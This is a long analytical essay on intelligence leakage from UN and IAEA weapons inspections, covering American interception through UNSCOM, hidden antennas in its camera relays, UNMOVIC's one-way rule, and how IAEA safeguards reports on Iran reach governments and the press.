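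Their defence is convincing for the recording itself. UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to listen to these units and could not have separated the two kinds of traffic in advance. The same reasoning covers the codebreakers, who had to read a message to know what it was about.

A Clinton administration official told Gellman that it was impossible to distinguish the security apparatus from the concealment apparatus for purposes of intelligence gathering. That argument does not cover keeping messages unrelated to weapons, because once the NSA had translated a message, its staff could usually tell whether it concerned weapons. They sorted the messages this way to decide what Butler and Duelfer would see. They could have deleted the rest, as Ritter said his own team had done, but the United States kept them.

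The choice of frequencies after March 1998 is also a problem for the defence. The boxes followed traffic that interested the NSA, which had its own reasons for listening to Iraq. If the agency chose only frequencies that UNSCOM needed, anything else it heard was still a by-product, but if it added others, it collected that intelligence deliberately. The Post's account does not settle which it did, and UNSCOM had no independent way to find out.

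Officials also played down the value of the material they had kept. One told Time that it "helped us only moderately", and another asked whether they were "supposed to put our fingers in our ears". Officials told the Post that it had been of little value to the American campaign against the Iraqi government. These statements may be true, but to make that last judgment, someone must have considered what the material offered the campaign. The statements also do not address the complaint about access, since an intelligence service can misuse an inspectorate and still learn little.

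Reports conflict on whether the monitoring continued after UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998. Time said the devices left with the inspectors' baggage, while Lippman and Gellman saw indications that the monitoring had continued. If it did, the by-product defence would no longer apply, because there were no inspections left to support.

The Security Council had asked member states to help UNSCOM find and destroy banned weapons, and intercepting messages was a reasonable way to do that. A White House aide who told Time that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq" was confusing this method with the purpose. The Council had not asked member states to collect intelligence on Saddam Hussein's bodyguards for themselves, but the United States used access it had gained through UNSCOM to do so. This counts as leakage even if the United States never acted on the intelligence.

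### The antennas in the camera system

The other operation began with UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites. They originally ran on batteries and recorded onto tape, so someone had to drive out periodically to change both. UNSCOM wanted to watch the footage live in Baghdad, and the United States offered to build a system of radio relays.

The Washington Post reported on 2 March 1999 that the American technicians who installed the system had hidden antennas in it. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, which summarised the report for Arms Control Today, said that UNSCOM obtained the equipment in 1996 and that the antennas intercepted microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, also citing the Post, reported that at least two other technicians, whom the US government had lent to UNSCOM to run the cameras,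 worked for the CIA. The Post said the spying had lasted three years.

A former NSA employee explained to Vest and Madsen why an agency with satellites would still want receivers on the ground. A satellite picks up signals from such a large area that the right one is hard to find, and a weak signal may not reach it at all. The camera relays would have solved both problems because they gave American technicians a lawful reason to install radio equipment near places of military interest and to return to maintain it.

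Barton Gellman of the Post told Frontline that the CIA had concealed from UNSCOM that the installers were covert operatives. He said they had built "a Trojan horse" and learned a lot about Iraq's military, most of it unrelated to UNSCOM's mission.

If the report is accurate, the by-product defence does not apply to this operation. The radio scanners picked up extra information because the Iraqis mixed two kinds of traffic on the same frequencies. The antennas, according to Springer, were there to gather information unrelated to banned weapons, and UNSCOM neither knew about them nor received the results.

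The Post relied on unnamed American officials and documents. Frontline presented the camera story as one of Ritter's that the Post had first revealed, so he may have been one of the newspaper's sources. If so, his later statements do not independently confirm the Post's account. The technical details and the reported documents still make the story more than a rumour.

The American government did not confirm the story. Springer reported that White House and State Department spokesmen refused to comment directly, citing intelligence considerations. The White House spokesman David Leavy said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM against Iraqi concealment. He declined to say whether the United States had kept UNSCOM uninformed, and he warned against treating everything former employees said as "sacrosanct". *Spying in Iraq*, by the media watchdog FAIR (2002), quoted the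 Post as saying that the CIA, Pentagon, White House and State Department "declined to repeat any categorical denials".

This reluctance is only weak evidence that the antennas existed, because governments often refuse to discuss intelligence whether or not a report is true. But the same administration had freely described the radio interception in January, when it thought the details would help its case.

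Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied knowing about the antennas. Their denials are consistent with the Post's report, which also said that UNSCOM did not know. Neither Ekéus nor Butler claimed to know firsthand that the operation had taken place. Ekéus told Frontline that it was wrong and showed "a fatal lack of judgment" by whoever had ordered it, while Butler said more cautiously that it would have been wrong "if that happened".

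Ritter did suggest that someone at UNSCOM might have known about secret American activity. He told Frontline that he had once reported something suspicious to Duelfer, who said he could not talk about it and warned him that the FBI might become involved if he kept investigating. Ritter is the only source for this account, and he did not say what he had found, so it does not show that Duelfer knew about the antennas.

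### Did UNSCOM's information help choose bombing targets?

From 16 to 19 December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox, after Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. The Security Council had not approved the campaign. Critics soon alleged that American planners had used information from UNSCOM to choose the targets.

*Desert Fox Delivery* (Arkin, 1999), a Washington Post article by an independent defence analyst, made the most detailed case. Arkin studied the list of 100 targets and communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. He counted 49 targets connected with the regime, including palaces, secret police and guard units, but only 13 connected with chemical and biological weapons or ballistic missiles. Most of the others were air defences.

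Arkin wrote that planners had turned UNSCOM's inspection folders into folders for the pilots. In 1991 American aircraft had hit only two sites associated with protecting Saddam Hussein, but in 1998 such sites made up a fifth of the targets. The target list named individual battalions of the Special Republican Guard and the buildings they used. The American commander had asked for sites that analysts could identify with high certainty, which would have made information from people who had been inside them especially valuable.

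This evidence was circumstantial, however. Arkin did not name an official who had seen a planner use an UNSCOM folder, or quote from such a folder. His list shows that the United States knew far more about these units than it had in 1991, but it had also had seven years to study satellite photographs and question defectors. The units could have been listed without a leak, because they were hiding weapons and the Pentagon had given them their own category on the target list, "WMD security".

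Ritter gave a more specific example on Frontline, a Special Republican Guard barracks in Tikrit that he said no one had known about before his team discovered it. Bombs hit the two places in the barracks where the commander and Saddam Hussein's bodyguards slept. Ritter concluded that the targeting information could only have come from his team.

Butler told the programme that he strongly doubted it. He thought the Pentagon had too many other sources to rely on any one of them for something as serious as targeting, and that Ritter could not know. He was probably right about Ritter, who knew what his own team had seen but not everything American intelligence had learned from other people. But even if planners did not need UNSCOM's information, they may have used it anyway. They had the opportunity, since Ritter has said that he discussed the Special Republican Guard with American experts.

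In another version of the charge, *Saddam's Best Friend* (Hersh 1999), published in the New Yorker, reported that American technicians had used the intercepted messages to find a pattern in Saddam Hussein's movements. According to Hersh, Saddam regularly met his mistresses at two sites, one near Tikrit and the other in suburban Baghdad, and cruise missiles destroyed both in December. The match between the meeting places and the targets is striking, but the United States could have identified the sites in another way.

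Officials conceded to Time that the 1998 devices had recorded information that could provide details on possible bombing targets, but they did not say that anyone had used it for this purpose. Leavy later said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had gone into "regime-change activities", a phrase that may or may not include air strikes.

Some later summaries sounded more certain than the original reporting. Arms Control Today wrote that, according to the Post and the Globe, the intelligence had helped Washington target the regime. Lynch's article in the Globe had said this was unclear, although it noted that the bombing had struck several organisations UNSCOM was studying.

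The public evidence does not establish which targets, if any, American planners chose because of what they had learned through UNSCOM. They are unlikely to have ignored all of it, especially what they had learned about the missile plants that UNSCOM's cameras monitored.

### The main claims and the evidence

In the table, "strong" means officials admitted the point or a document from the time supports it. "Moderate" means several sources or detailed reporting support it, but officials have not confirmed it. "Weak" means it rests mainly on one person's account or on inference.

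| Claim | Who made it | Who confirmed or denied it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM approved radio interception in 1996 to study how Iraq hid weapons | Ritter and unnamed officials | Ekéus and the Clinton administration confirmed it | Strong |
| American spies worked undercover on inspection teams | Ritter; unnamed US officials in the New York Times | Officials denied that Americans reported outside UNSCOM's channels | Strong that they were there; moderate on what they did |
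| The United States took control of the interception in 1998 | Ritter | US officials confirmed it; Butler denied handing it over | Strong |
| The United States pushed Britain and Israel out | Ritter | US officials cited inspectors' safety | Weak |
| The United States kept intercepts that it did not share with UNSCOM | Unnamed US officials in Lippman and Gellman | The officials themselves admitted it | Strong |
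| The United States withheld material that UNSCOM needed | Ekéus in his 1996 memo; Ritter | US officials said they had shared everything relevant | Strong for 1996; weak for 1998 |
| US technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera system | Unnamed officials and documents in the Washington Post | The White House and State Department would not comment directly; Annan, Butler and Ekéus denied knowledge | Moderate |
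| Inspection files helped choose Desert Fox targets | Arkin; Ritter | Butler strongly doubted Ritter's version | Moderate for some use; weak for any particular target |
| Intercepts helped choose Desert Fox targets | Hersh | Officials told Time only that the intercepts could provide target details | Weak |

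## The end of UNSCOM and the one-way rule for its successor

UNSCOM had already lost its access to Iraq when newspapers reported the American spying in January 1999. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, an interview with Scoblic (1999), Butler dated the crisis from 3 August 1998, when Iraq stopped all disarmament work. Iraq broke with UNSCOM completely in October, which also ended the monitoring of its factories. Crossette reported that inspectors returned in November but met more obstruction. They left on 16 December, the day the American and British bombing began. Iraq then said UNSCOM could return only with a new leader and structure, and in the week the spying reports appeared, it ruled out inspections of any kind.

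The disclosures did not stop the inspections. The spying may have hardened Iraq's resistance earlier, since Iraq had long complained that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence, and had barred American inspectors for a time. But Iraq's later behaviour suggests that spying was not its main objection. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff would work for the UN and give intelligence services nothing in return for their help. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out too, until September 2002, when the United States was building up forces for a possible invasion. Perhaps Iraq did not trust the new rules, but it also wanted an end to sanctions and bombing, which those rules could not provide.

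### What the disclosures cost

The disclosures made UNSCOM much harder to revive. Diplomats told Crossette in January that the disclosures had reduced the chances that the inspection system would survive and that Butler would stay on. Butler told an Australian newspaper that he was thinking of leaving when his contract ran out in June, and he left then. But he had powerful critics before the scandal. Russia had put the most pressure on him, and both Russia and China complained that he made decisions without consulting them.

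Butler defended his record by telling Scoblic that UNSCOM had used less intelligence help in 1998 than in the two years before, because he had turned down some proposals. That may be true of the number of operations, but it does not address the complaint about the radio interception, since the United States took over the equipment for it that same year.

The Security Council was also divided before January 1999. Russia and France had been pressing since late 1997 to end the active search for weapons and move to long-term monitoring. By July 1999, in Butler's account, Russia, China, France and Malaysia wanted the Iraq crisis to end, while Britain, the Netherlands and the United States insisted that Iraq still had to disarm. The other members were looking for a diplomatic way out.

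Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC, passed with 11 votes in favor and none against, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999). Ekéus said in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that France, Russia and China had hardly any problem with the weapons provisions and abstained because the resolution was too vague about lifting sanctions. The scandal gave UNSCOM's opponents a good argument for abolishing it, but they had other reasons for wanting a softer policy.

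Iraq went almost four years without inspections. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concluded that Iraq had used the gap to work on banned missiles. Outsiders also had to guess about Iraq's other weapons programs. Butler said in 1999 that he felt certain Iraq was making chemical and biological agents again, but American forces found no such weapons after they invaded in 2003. It is uncertain how much of this harm the spying caused, because Iraq might have kept any inspectorate out for most of that time.

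### The Amorim panel's remedies

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council asked Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, to chair a panel on how to restart inspections. According to Springer, 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. One was Charles Duelfer, who had been one of the two people at UNSCOM allowed to see the American intercepts. The panel's report, Amorim (1999), *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, did not mention the spying stories, but four of its paragraphs closely match UNSCOM's weaknesses.

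**Borrowed staff (paragraph 53).** Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid them, and Butler told Scoblic he was "perfectly aware" that some of them reported home separately. He said he meant people from countries other than the United States, and refused to name them. Butler openly wanted to draw attention away from the Americans, but he was describing his own staff. His account supports Ritter's claim that private briefings were common.

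The panel wanted the UN to employ people directly wherever it could, limit the use of staff provided free of charge, and hold everyone to an enforceable agreement. All appointees would come under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars UN staff from taking instructions from governments and governments from trying to influence them. Resolution 1284 adopted the Article 100 rule and left UNMOVIC's chairman to work out the details, using the panel's other advice "as appropriate".

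UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) applied the rule strictly. The UN would pay the staff and give contracts to outside specialists called in for an inspection. Experts provided free of charge could serve only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval.

Ekéus objected that UNSCOM's borrowed experts already had the same contractual duties as other UN field staff. He was right about the duties, but the new contracts changed who could reward or punish an inspector. The contracts could not remove every outside influence, since a missile engineer working for the UN may still hope for a job at a national laboratory afterwards.

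**Donated equipment (paragraph 55).** UNSCOM had accepted surveillance equipment that it could not fully check, including the camera system in which American technicians allegedly hid antennas. The panel recommended specifications for all monitoring equipment, including power units, and maintenance by qualified people. It also wanted the inspectorate to buy new technology independently. Inspectors can compare a device with its specification and ask about any part that should not be there, but someone has to open the device first, and the panel did not ask for that.

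UNMOVIC adopted only part of this remedy. Its own technical division became responsible for installing and maintaining equipment, so it no longer needed technicians lent by a government for that work. However, the division would obtain the equipment in cooperation with governments as well as the UN's purchasing offices.

To address loose handling of information, the panel asked for clear procedures for receiving, storing and sharing sensitive information (paragraph 56). It wanted to keep inspection plans secret and to reassure governments that their sources were safe, so that they would supply more information. Achieving these aims would not protect Iraqi secrets unrelated to weapons. UNMOVIC adopted the recommendation by creating one office for outside information and opening its database only to staff who needed a particular item.

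Under Ekéus, information had also flowed back to the governments that helped UNSCOM. The panel said the "substantive relationship with intelligence providers should be one-way only", although inspectors could talk to providers to clarify what they had received (paragraph 57). It added that nobody should use the monitoring system for any purpose outside the Council's resolutions.

UNMOVIC adopted the one-way rule but slightly widened the exception. Under its plan, staff could also tell providers what would particularly interest the inspectorate. Like UNSCOM's requests for U-2 flights, this would show governments what the inspectors were interested in.

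The panel also wanted the UN to depend less on others for analysis. American analysts had seen UNSCOM's U-2 film first, and the NSA had decoded the commission's recordings. The panel recommended more in-house scientific analysis and saw advantages in the UN drawing its own conclusions from aerial and satellite pictures. UNMOVIC set up its own unit to interpret such images.

Oversight improved less, although UNMOVIC's College of Commissioners would meet at least every three months, while UNSCOM's commissioners had met twice a year. The panel had suggested that such a body might consider Iraq's complaints about inspections, and that a representative of a non-permanent Council member might chair it. Under UNMOVIC's plan, the College gave advice and UNMOVIC's own chairman presided. The plan gave no outside body the specific job of checking what information reached governments.

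### How Hans Blix applied the rule

Annan first nominated Ekéus to lead UNMOVIC, but the Council would not agree. It settled on Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer and diplomat who had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. On his first day, 1 March 2000, Blix promised "clear and rigid" rules for intelligence (Aita 2000, *Blix Takes Over UN Weapons Inspectors for Iraq*). He welcomed tips from governments but wanted several sources, because disinformation was common.

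Three months later Blix described the system in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*. A government would give its information to one UNMOVIC official, and only that official and Blix would see all of it. The official would judge whether it was credible, with help from a weapons specialist if necessary. The government would then decide whether inspectors could use it, since a visit to the right building might expose the source. The government would get nothing in return. Blix said he would throw out anyone he found working for another agency.

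Blix also limited the subject of inspections, saying that UNMOVIC was looking for banned weapons, not for Saddam Hussein or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns. This directly answered the worst complaints about UNSCOM. Yet he told Arms Control Today that he was not sure exactly what UNSCOM had done, had not investigated it, and did not think he needed to. He could write better employment contracts without an investigation, but knowing how somebody had hidden equipment the last time would have helped him guard against it.

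UNMOVIC's inspections ran from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. Its teams travelled through Cyprus and did not use Gateway, the allied briefing centre in Bahrain.

Blix described the results that June in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*. Governments gave him little intelligence at first, so he asked the American secretary of state and national security adviser for more. He received more intelligence after the Council passed resolution 1441 in November 2002 and after he and the head of the IAEA met President Bush. From about January he no longer complained about the number of sites. The United States also helped UNMOVIC run training courses and offered it equipment.

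Inspectors visited many of the sites suggested in the tips but found something in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, reported that one tip led to documents on enriching uranium with lasers. Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that the other visits had still helped, because they showed that the suspected items were not there.

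The one-way rule is a doubtful explanation for these results, because the intelligence services could hardly have led UNMOVIC to stocks of weapons that did not exist. The slow start may mean that the services kept their best leads from an inspectorate that would give them nothing in return. A simpler explanation is that governments were cautious with a new body and began to share more once the Council and the American president had backed it. Blix could not know what he had not received, but he pointed out that American teams had probably searched most of the remaining sites by June 2003 with no more success.

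This makes the record a poor test of whether a one-way inspectorate can find hidden weapons, but better evidence that governments will give such an inspectorate intelligence, at least when they badly want it to find something.

Blix told Arms Control Today that UNMOVIC had shown an inspectorate could work with intelligence agencies and remain independent of them. He was judging his own work, but he could point out that Iraq never denied access to UNMOVIC, whereas it had often denied access to UNSCOM. The threat of invasion probably did more to secure that access than the intelligence rule did. Iraqi officials still occasionally accused his inspectors of spying.

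### What a provider still learns

A government can learn from its own tip even if the inspectorate sends nothing back. Suppose a defector says that a warehouse holds chemical shells, and an intelligence service passes this to UNMOVIC. If satellite images then show the inspectors' vehicles at the warehouse, the service can infer that UNMOVIC took the tip seriously. If the inspectors later report no chemical weapons there, the service learns about the defector's reliability as well as the warehouse. It can test an informant this way by passing several of that person's tips to the inspectors.

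UNMOVIC also had to publish or report its findings. Blix noted in 2000 that IAEA agreements made a state's information confidential, whereas UNMOVIC reported to the members of the Security Council. Those members included the United States and Britain, which had received UNSCOM's information by less formal routes. The one-way rule could restrict UNMOVIC's private replies to their intelligence services, but their governments would still receive its official findings.

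In a small example, Blix told the Council in February 2003 that some tips had led inspectors to conventional munitions, and that Iraq was evidently moving such arms around the country. This was worth mentioning because others might mistake the movements for the transport of banned weapons. But the United States was preparing to invade, and its military planners could also use the information, though it was probably of little value to them without locations.

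The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, thought the rule went too far. Like Kay, it wanted inspectors to tell a government whether its tip had been right, so that the next one would be better. If inspectors confirmed that a smuggled machine had reached Iraq, ISIS said, the supplier's government could prosecute the exporter. According to ISIS, such exchanges had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s.

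That is a strong argument for limited feedback, and the satellite tip that led Kay's team to the calutrons supports it. ISIS wanted a controlled procedure and opposed using inspectors for intelligence missions outside their mandate. UNSCOM's problem was that nobody independent enforced that boundary. A reply limited to "we found the machine" or "we found nothing" is easier to control than a conversation with an inspector who has just toured a guards' barracks.

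In practice, UNMOVIC seems to have moved partway towards this position. Blix later recalled that UNMOVIC had probably told governments whether their tips had led to anything, and he thought that was reasonable.

### Did UNMOVIC lose too much experience?

Hiring new people under UN contracts risked losing what UNSCOM's inspectors knew about Iraq's weapons programmes, the people who had run them and the gaps in Iraq's declarations. Ekéus called the inspectors "of the highest quality imaginable", although he had recruited many of them. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, reported that some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced inspectors out of UNMOVIC, and that Blix was resisting this.

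About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had gone by April 2000, but the new contracts did not cause most of the departures. Blix said most of those who had gone left after the operation in Baghdad collapsed at the end of 1998. The remaining staff could apply for UNMOVIC jobs in competition with outsiders. Their experience counted in their favour, but Blix refused to transfer them automatically.

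UNMOVIC also inherited UNSCOM's archives and planned a roster of trained specialists to call on for particular inspections. The roster kept some scarce expertise available without having governments pay the inspectors' salaries. The archives were a less complete substitute for experienced inspectors, because a file can record what an Iraqi engineer said in 1995 but may not explain why the inspector in the room doubted it.

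## Who sees the IAEA's inspection data and how it can get out

Unlike UNSCOM, the IAEA did not have to borrow most of its inspectors from governments. Blix (2000), who ran the agency in the 1990s, told a Yale interviewer that even its special team for Iraq came largely from experts already on its staff. But a government can learn a great deal without having anyone inside the agency, because the IAEA regularly sends its member states reports on what the inspectors found.

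A measurement from Iran illustrates the route. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and nuclear weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. In January 2023 inspectors took samples at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant that Iran had declared to the agency. The samples contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran said it was enriching only to 60. By the end of February, newspapers around the world had reported the figure.

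### From the plant to the laboratory

Iran knew who the IAEA's inspectors were before they arrived. States without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements based on INFCIRC/153, a 1972 model whose text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Under paragraph 85 of the model, the director general sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply.

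The state can also object to an inspector it has already accepted. Paragraph 9, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, allows this at any time and requires the agency to propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors. A state can therefore remove a suspected spy, or an unusually capable inspector, without having to prove anything, and the agency has no quick remedy.

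The Additional Protocol is a stricter agreement that the agency introduced in 1997 after missing Iraq's secret enrichment work. Under the protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. It was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025. Iran signed it in 2003 but has never brought it into force.

IAEA inspectors can make their own measurements, take samples, and install cameras and seals. Officials from the inspected state may accompany them throughout, so the state usually knows what the inspectors have collected, but not what the analysis will show. Some equipment also sends its readings out of the plant automatically. The IAEA collects and analyses this data elsewhere, according to a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit.

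At an enrichment plant, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths to pick up dust, because a single particle can reveal how highly enriched the uranium is. Blix said that nuclear work is unusual in leaving "fingerprints". According to him, American analysts learned before the IAEA did that Iraq was enriching uranium, by examining the clothes of American hostages whom Iraq had held at its Tuwaitha nuclear centre and then released.

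The agency has its own laboratory outside Vienna, but it also sends samples to a network of laboratories in member states. Some of these, including Los Alamos in the United States, design nuclear weapons for their governments. The agency labels the samples with code numbers to hide where they came from. This probably protects ordinary results well, but it is less effective for unusual ones, because an analyst who finds uranium enriched to 83.7 per cent can make a good guess at the country.

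The results go back to the agency's safeguards department, whose staff compare them with the state's declarations and with any other information they have. The inspected state also gets the results. In this case, according to Egypt Independent, the agency told Iran that the particles were "inconsistent" with the enrichment level it had declared and asked where they came from.

### What a state can keep out of the agency's files

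Paragraph 8 of the standard agreement limits how much information the agency holds and could therefore lose. The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors study especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The state must keep that information available there in case inspectors need to check it again.

Companies can also benefit from this rule. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for deciding whether a company's design information should stay in the country. It considers both the company's competitive position and the IAEA's duty to protect commercial secrets. The NRC decides separately whether to withhold the information from the public, so it can keep a drawing from the public and still send it to the IAEA.

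Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state request managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. A state can do this to protect commercial secrets, to keep people and material safe, or to stop the spread of information that would help others build weapons. For example, an operator might cover the control screens in a centrifuge hall while an inspector wipes the floor for samples. But the limits must not prevent the agency from giving credible assurance that nobody is hiding nuclear material or activities there.

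Neither protection would have kept the Fordow result secret, because the enrichment level was what the inspectors had come to check. These rules work best for secrets that inspectors might come across while checking something else.

### Secrecy inside the agency

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that founded the agency, forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency or to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. Member states promise not to try to influence them. Paragraph 5 of the standard safeguards agreement lets staff see a particular piece of information only if they need it for their safeguards duties.

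The Additional Protocol requires a "stringent regime" for confidential information, and the IAEA's Board endorsed the main rules in 1997. Iran's ambassador summarised them in a letter that the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). A state can ask the agency to classify a document as safeguards confidential, and the agency then needs that state's consent to declassify it. People who leave the agency must confirm that they are not taking confidential safeguards documents, and they must never disclose what they learned.

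Yukiya Amano, director general from 2009 to 2019, told members of Iran's parliament during a 2015 visit that the agency took these rules seriously and would follow them, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran*.

The agency can dismiss an employee who leaks information, but it has much less power over a former one. Its rules, like UNMOVIC's contracts, cannot stop an inspector from hoping for a government job at home afterwards.

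The Chemical Weapons Convention contains more detailed rules. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires every post at the inspectorate to have a written description of the confidential information its holder may see. It also requires the head of the inspectorate to investigate promptly if any member state alleges a breach, whereas the IAEA's Additional Protocol only requires the agency to have some procedure for alleged breaches. A state under suspicion could tie up an inspectorate with complaints if each one triggered an investigation, but an honest state would get more than an assurance from the director general.

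### From the Director General's report to the press

Paragraph 5 also bars the agency from communicating the results outside its staff to "any State, organization or person". The agency may still give the Board specific information, as far as its safeguards work requires.

This exception is large. The Statute reserves ten of the Board's 35 seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and in practice the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain always have seats. These countries also have some of the world's most capable intelligence services, so the governments best able to exploit the agency's most sensitive reports receive them by design.

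The reports also reach many governments that are not on the Board. The Associated Press' *UN report* (2023) described the confidential report on Fordow as having gone to member states generally. The agency distributes the reports through GovAtom, a restricted website for member states. In its 2021 letter, Iran said that by its own count the site had over 1,000 users, and complained that some of them had already left their countries' missions in Vienna.

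If a state breaks its agreement, even more governments can learn what inspectors found. Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that the IAEA's Statute provides for reporting non-compliance to all the agency's members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

A diplomat in Vienna who receives a report normally sends it home, where the foreign ministry can share it with the intelligence service. The secrecy rule in paragraph 5 applies to the IAEA but does not restrict what governments do with the reports they receive.

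Reporters usually get the reports quickly. The Associated Press (AP) saw the Fordow report on 28 February 2023, the day the IAEA issued it. On 31 May 2025 the AP obtained another confidential report within hours, and Fortune (2025) published the AP's story. That report put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 408.6 kilograms, 133.8 kilograms more than in February. In 2026 Murphy of Reuters saw a further report, which gave new details about activity at Isfahan, one of Iran's main nuclear sites. The Institute for Science and International Security, which had criticised UNMOVIC's one-way rule, often posts the full text of such reports on its website.

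These press leaks break the agency's rules, but they probably give the major intelligence services little new information, because their governments already have the reports. The leaks mainly benefit the public and the intelligence services of the few countries that don't belong to the agency.

The Fordow figure also leaked before the agency reported it. *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress* (Davenport, 2023) dates Bloomberg's first story to 18 February, ten days before the agency informed its members. Agency staff and Iran already knew the result by then, and the agency may have told a few governments informally. Bloomberg cited two senior diplomats, which suggests that at least one government's representatives had the figure early, but the source has never become public.

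This leak did some harm because it came out while the agency was still asking Iran for an explanation. Iran denied deciding to enrich beyond 60 per cent and said unintended fluctuations might have produced the particles. At the end of May the agency reported that its information was not inconsistent with this account and that it had no further questions for the time being. By then the first story had been circulating for more than three months.

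### What an intelligence service can do with a lawful report

The quantities in these reports help a foreign government estimate how soon a state could build a bomb. The agency calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025. According to Murphy, that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Analysts can also compare successive reports to see how fast a plant is producing. If an informant has told them that the stock is half the reported size, they know to be careful with that informant.

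Governments are supposed to use the reports for most of this, since safeguards exist to warn them in time if a state is diverting nuclear material. But using the same reports to decide which storage hall to bomb would be leakage.

Locations are more useful than quantities for that purpose. If a state has recently moved its uranium to a tunnel, a report that names the tunnel could save an intelligence service months of work. Naming Fordow reveals nothing new, because the United States, Britain and France disclosed the plant's existence in 2009. Iran asked the agency as early as 2005 to bear in mind the threat of armed attack on its plants.

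The agency could put less in its reports. Iran's letter argues that the Board may publish only summarised information, and only if the state concerned agrees, and paragraph 5 supports that reading. The argument is harder to apply to what Board members see in confidence, because they have to judge whether a state is complying and can hardly do so without knowing how much uranium it has. But they may not always need to know which building it is in. The agency could give the exact location only to the inspectors who need it, and tell the Board whether they found everything where the state said it was.

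That would protect the inspected state from Board members' intelligence services, but it would also make the Board rely more on the agency's judgement. Governments that distrust the state are likely to resist this, especially when the state has moved material without telling the inspectors.

### Intelligence and experts from member states

Governments also send information to the agency. Under Article VIII of the Statute, each member decides what information would be helpful and should provide it. After the discoveries in Iraq, Blix told the Board in 1991 that the agency needed better access to information as well as to sites.

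During the inspections in Iraq, governments at first gave their intelligence to UNSCOM, which chose the sites to inspect, including the IAEA's. Blix said that governments gradually began briefing people in Vienna too, because the IAEA's chief inspectors needed to hear the information directly.

The agency soon used intelligence outside Iraq too, when in February 1993 it showed the Board American satellite photographs of two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. The Board demanded access to both. North Korea protested that the agency was relying on a hostile country's intelligence, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency was within its mandate because the photographs concerned nuclear material. North Korea could still present the inspection as an American operation, and any state that wants to keep inspectors out can do the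 same.

In later cases, more states supplied information. The agency's November 2011 report on Iran's suspected weapons research used information from more than ten member states, along with the agency's own findings. The agency also has to check that the documents it receives are authentic. In February 2003 the United States gave it documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and in March the agency exposed them as forgeries.

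Paragraph 5 has much the same effect as UNMOVIC's one-way rule. The agency may not privately send its inspection results to a government that gave it a tip, although that government may read about them in the next report to the Board.

Some member states also provide and pay for specialists who work for the agency, usually in Vienna. The agency calls them cost-free experts. Many develop equipment, software or methods of analysis. They give the agency skills that its regular budget would not cover, and they owe it the same secrecy as other staff.

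The IAEA depends less on experts paid for by governments than UNSCOM did on its borrowed experts, because the IAEA's supplement a permanent staff. But someone who maintains a database may be able to see information about many countries, while an inspector knows mainly the plants he or she has visited. The agency therefore has good reason to pay for its most sensitive computer posts itself.

### Interception and theft from outside

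Employment rules don't stop a government from listening to the inspectorate's phone calls. On 12 December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepts of calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, and Iranian diplomats. Three unnamed US officials told the newspaper that the administration was searching the intercepts for grounds to remove him. Officials who had read the intercepts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing.

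The American government did not publicly confirm the interception, so the evidence is a detailed report from several anonymous officials. It is still fairly persuasive, because the officials were describing conduct that embarrassed their own government. The IAEA's spokesman said the agency had always assumed such things happened. Washington had opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but the Board gave him one in 2005.

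If the report is right, the United States could learn how the agency's head was handling Iran before the Board did, and could hear what Iranian diplomats told him in confidence. Earlier in 2004, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation had reported, also from unnamed sources, that Western intelligence services monitored Blix's mobile phone whenever he was in Iraq for UNMOVIC. If so, his one-way rule would not have stopped those services from hearing whatever he said about the inspections on that phone.

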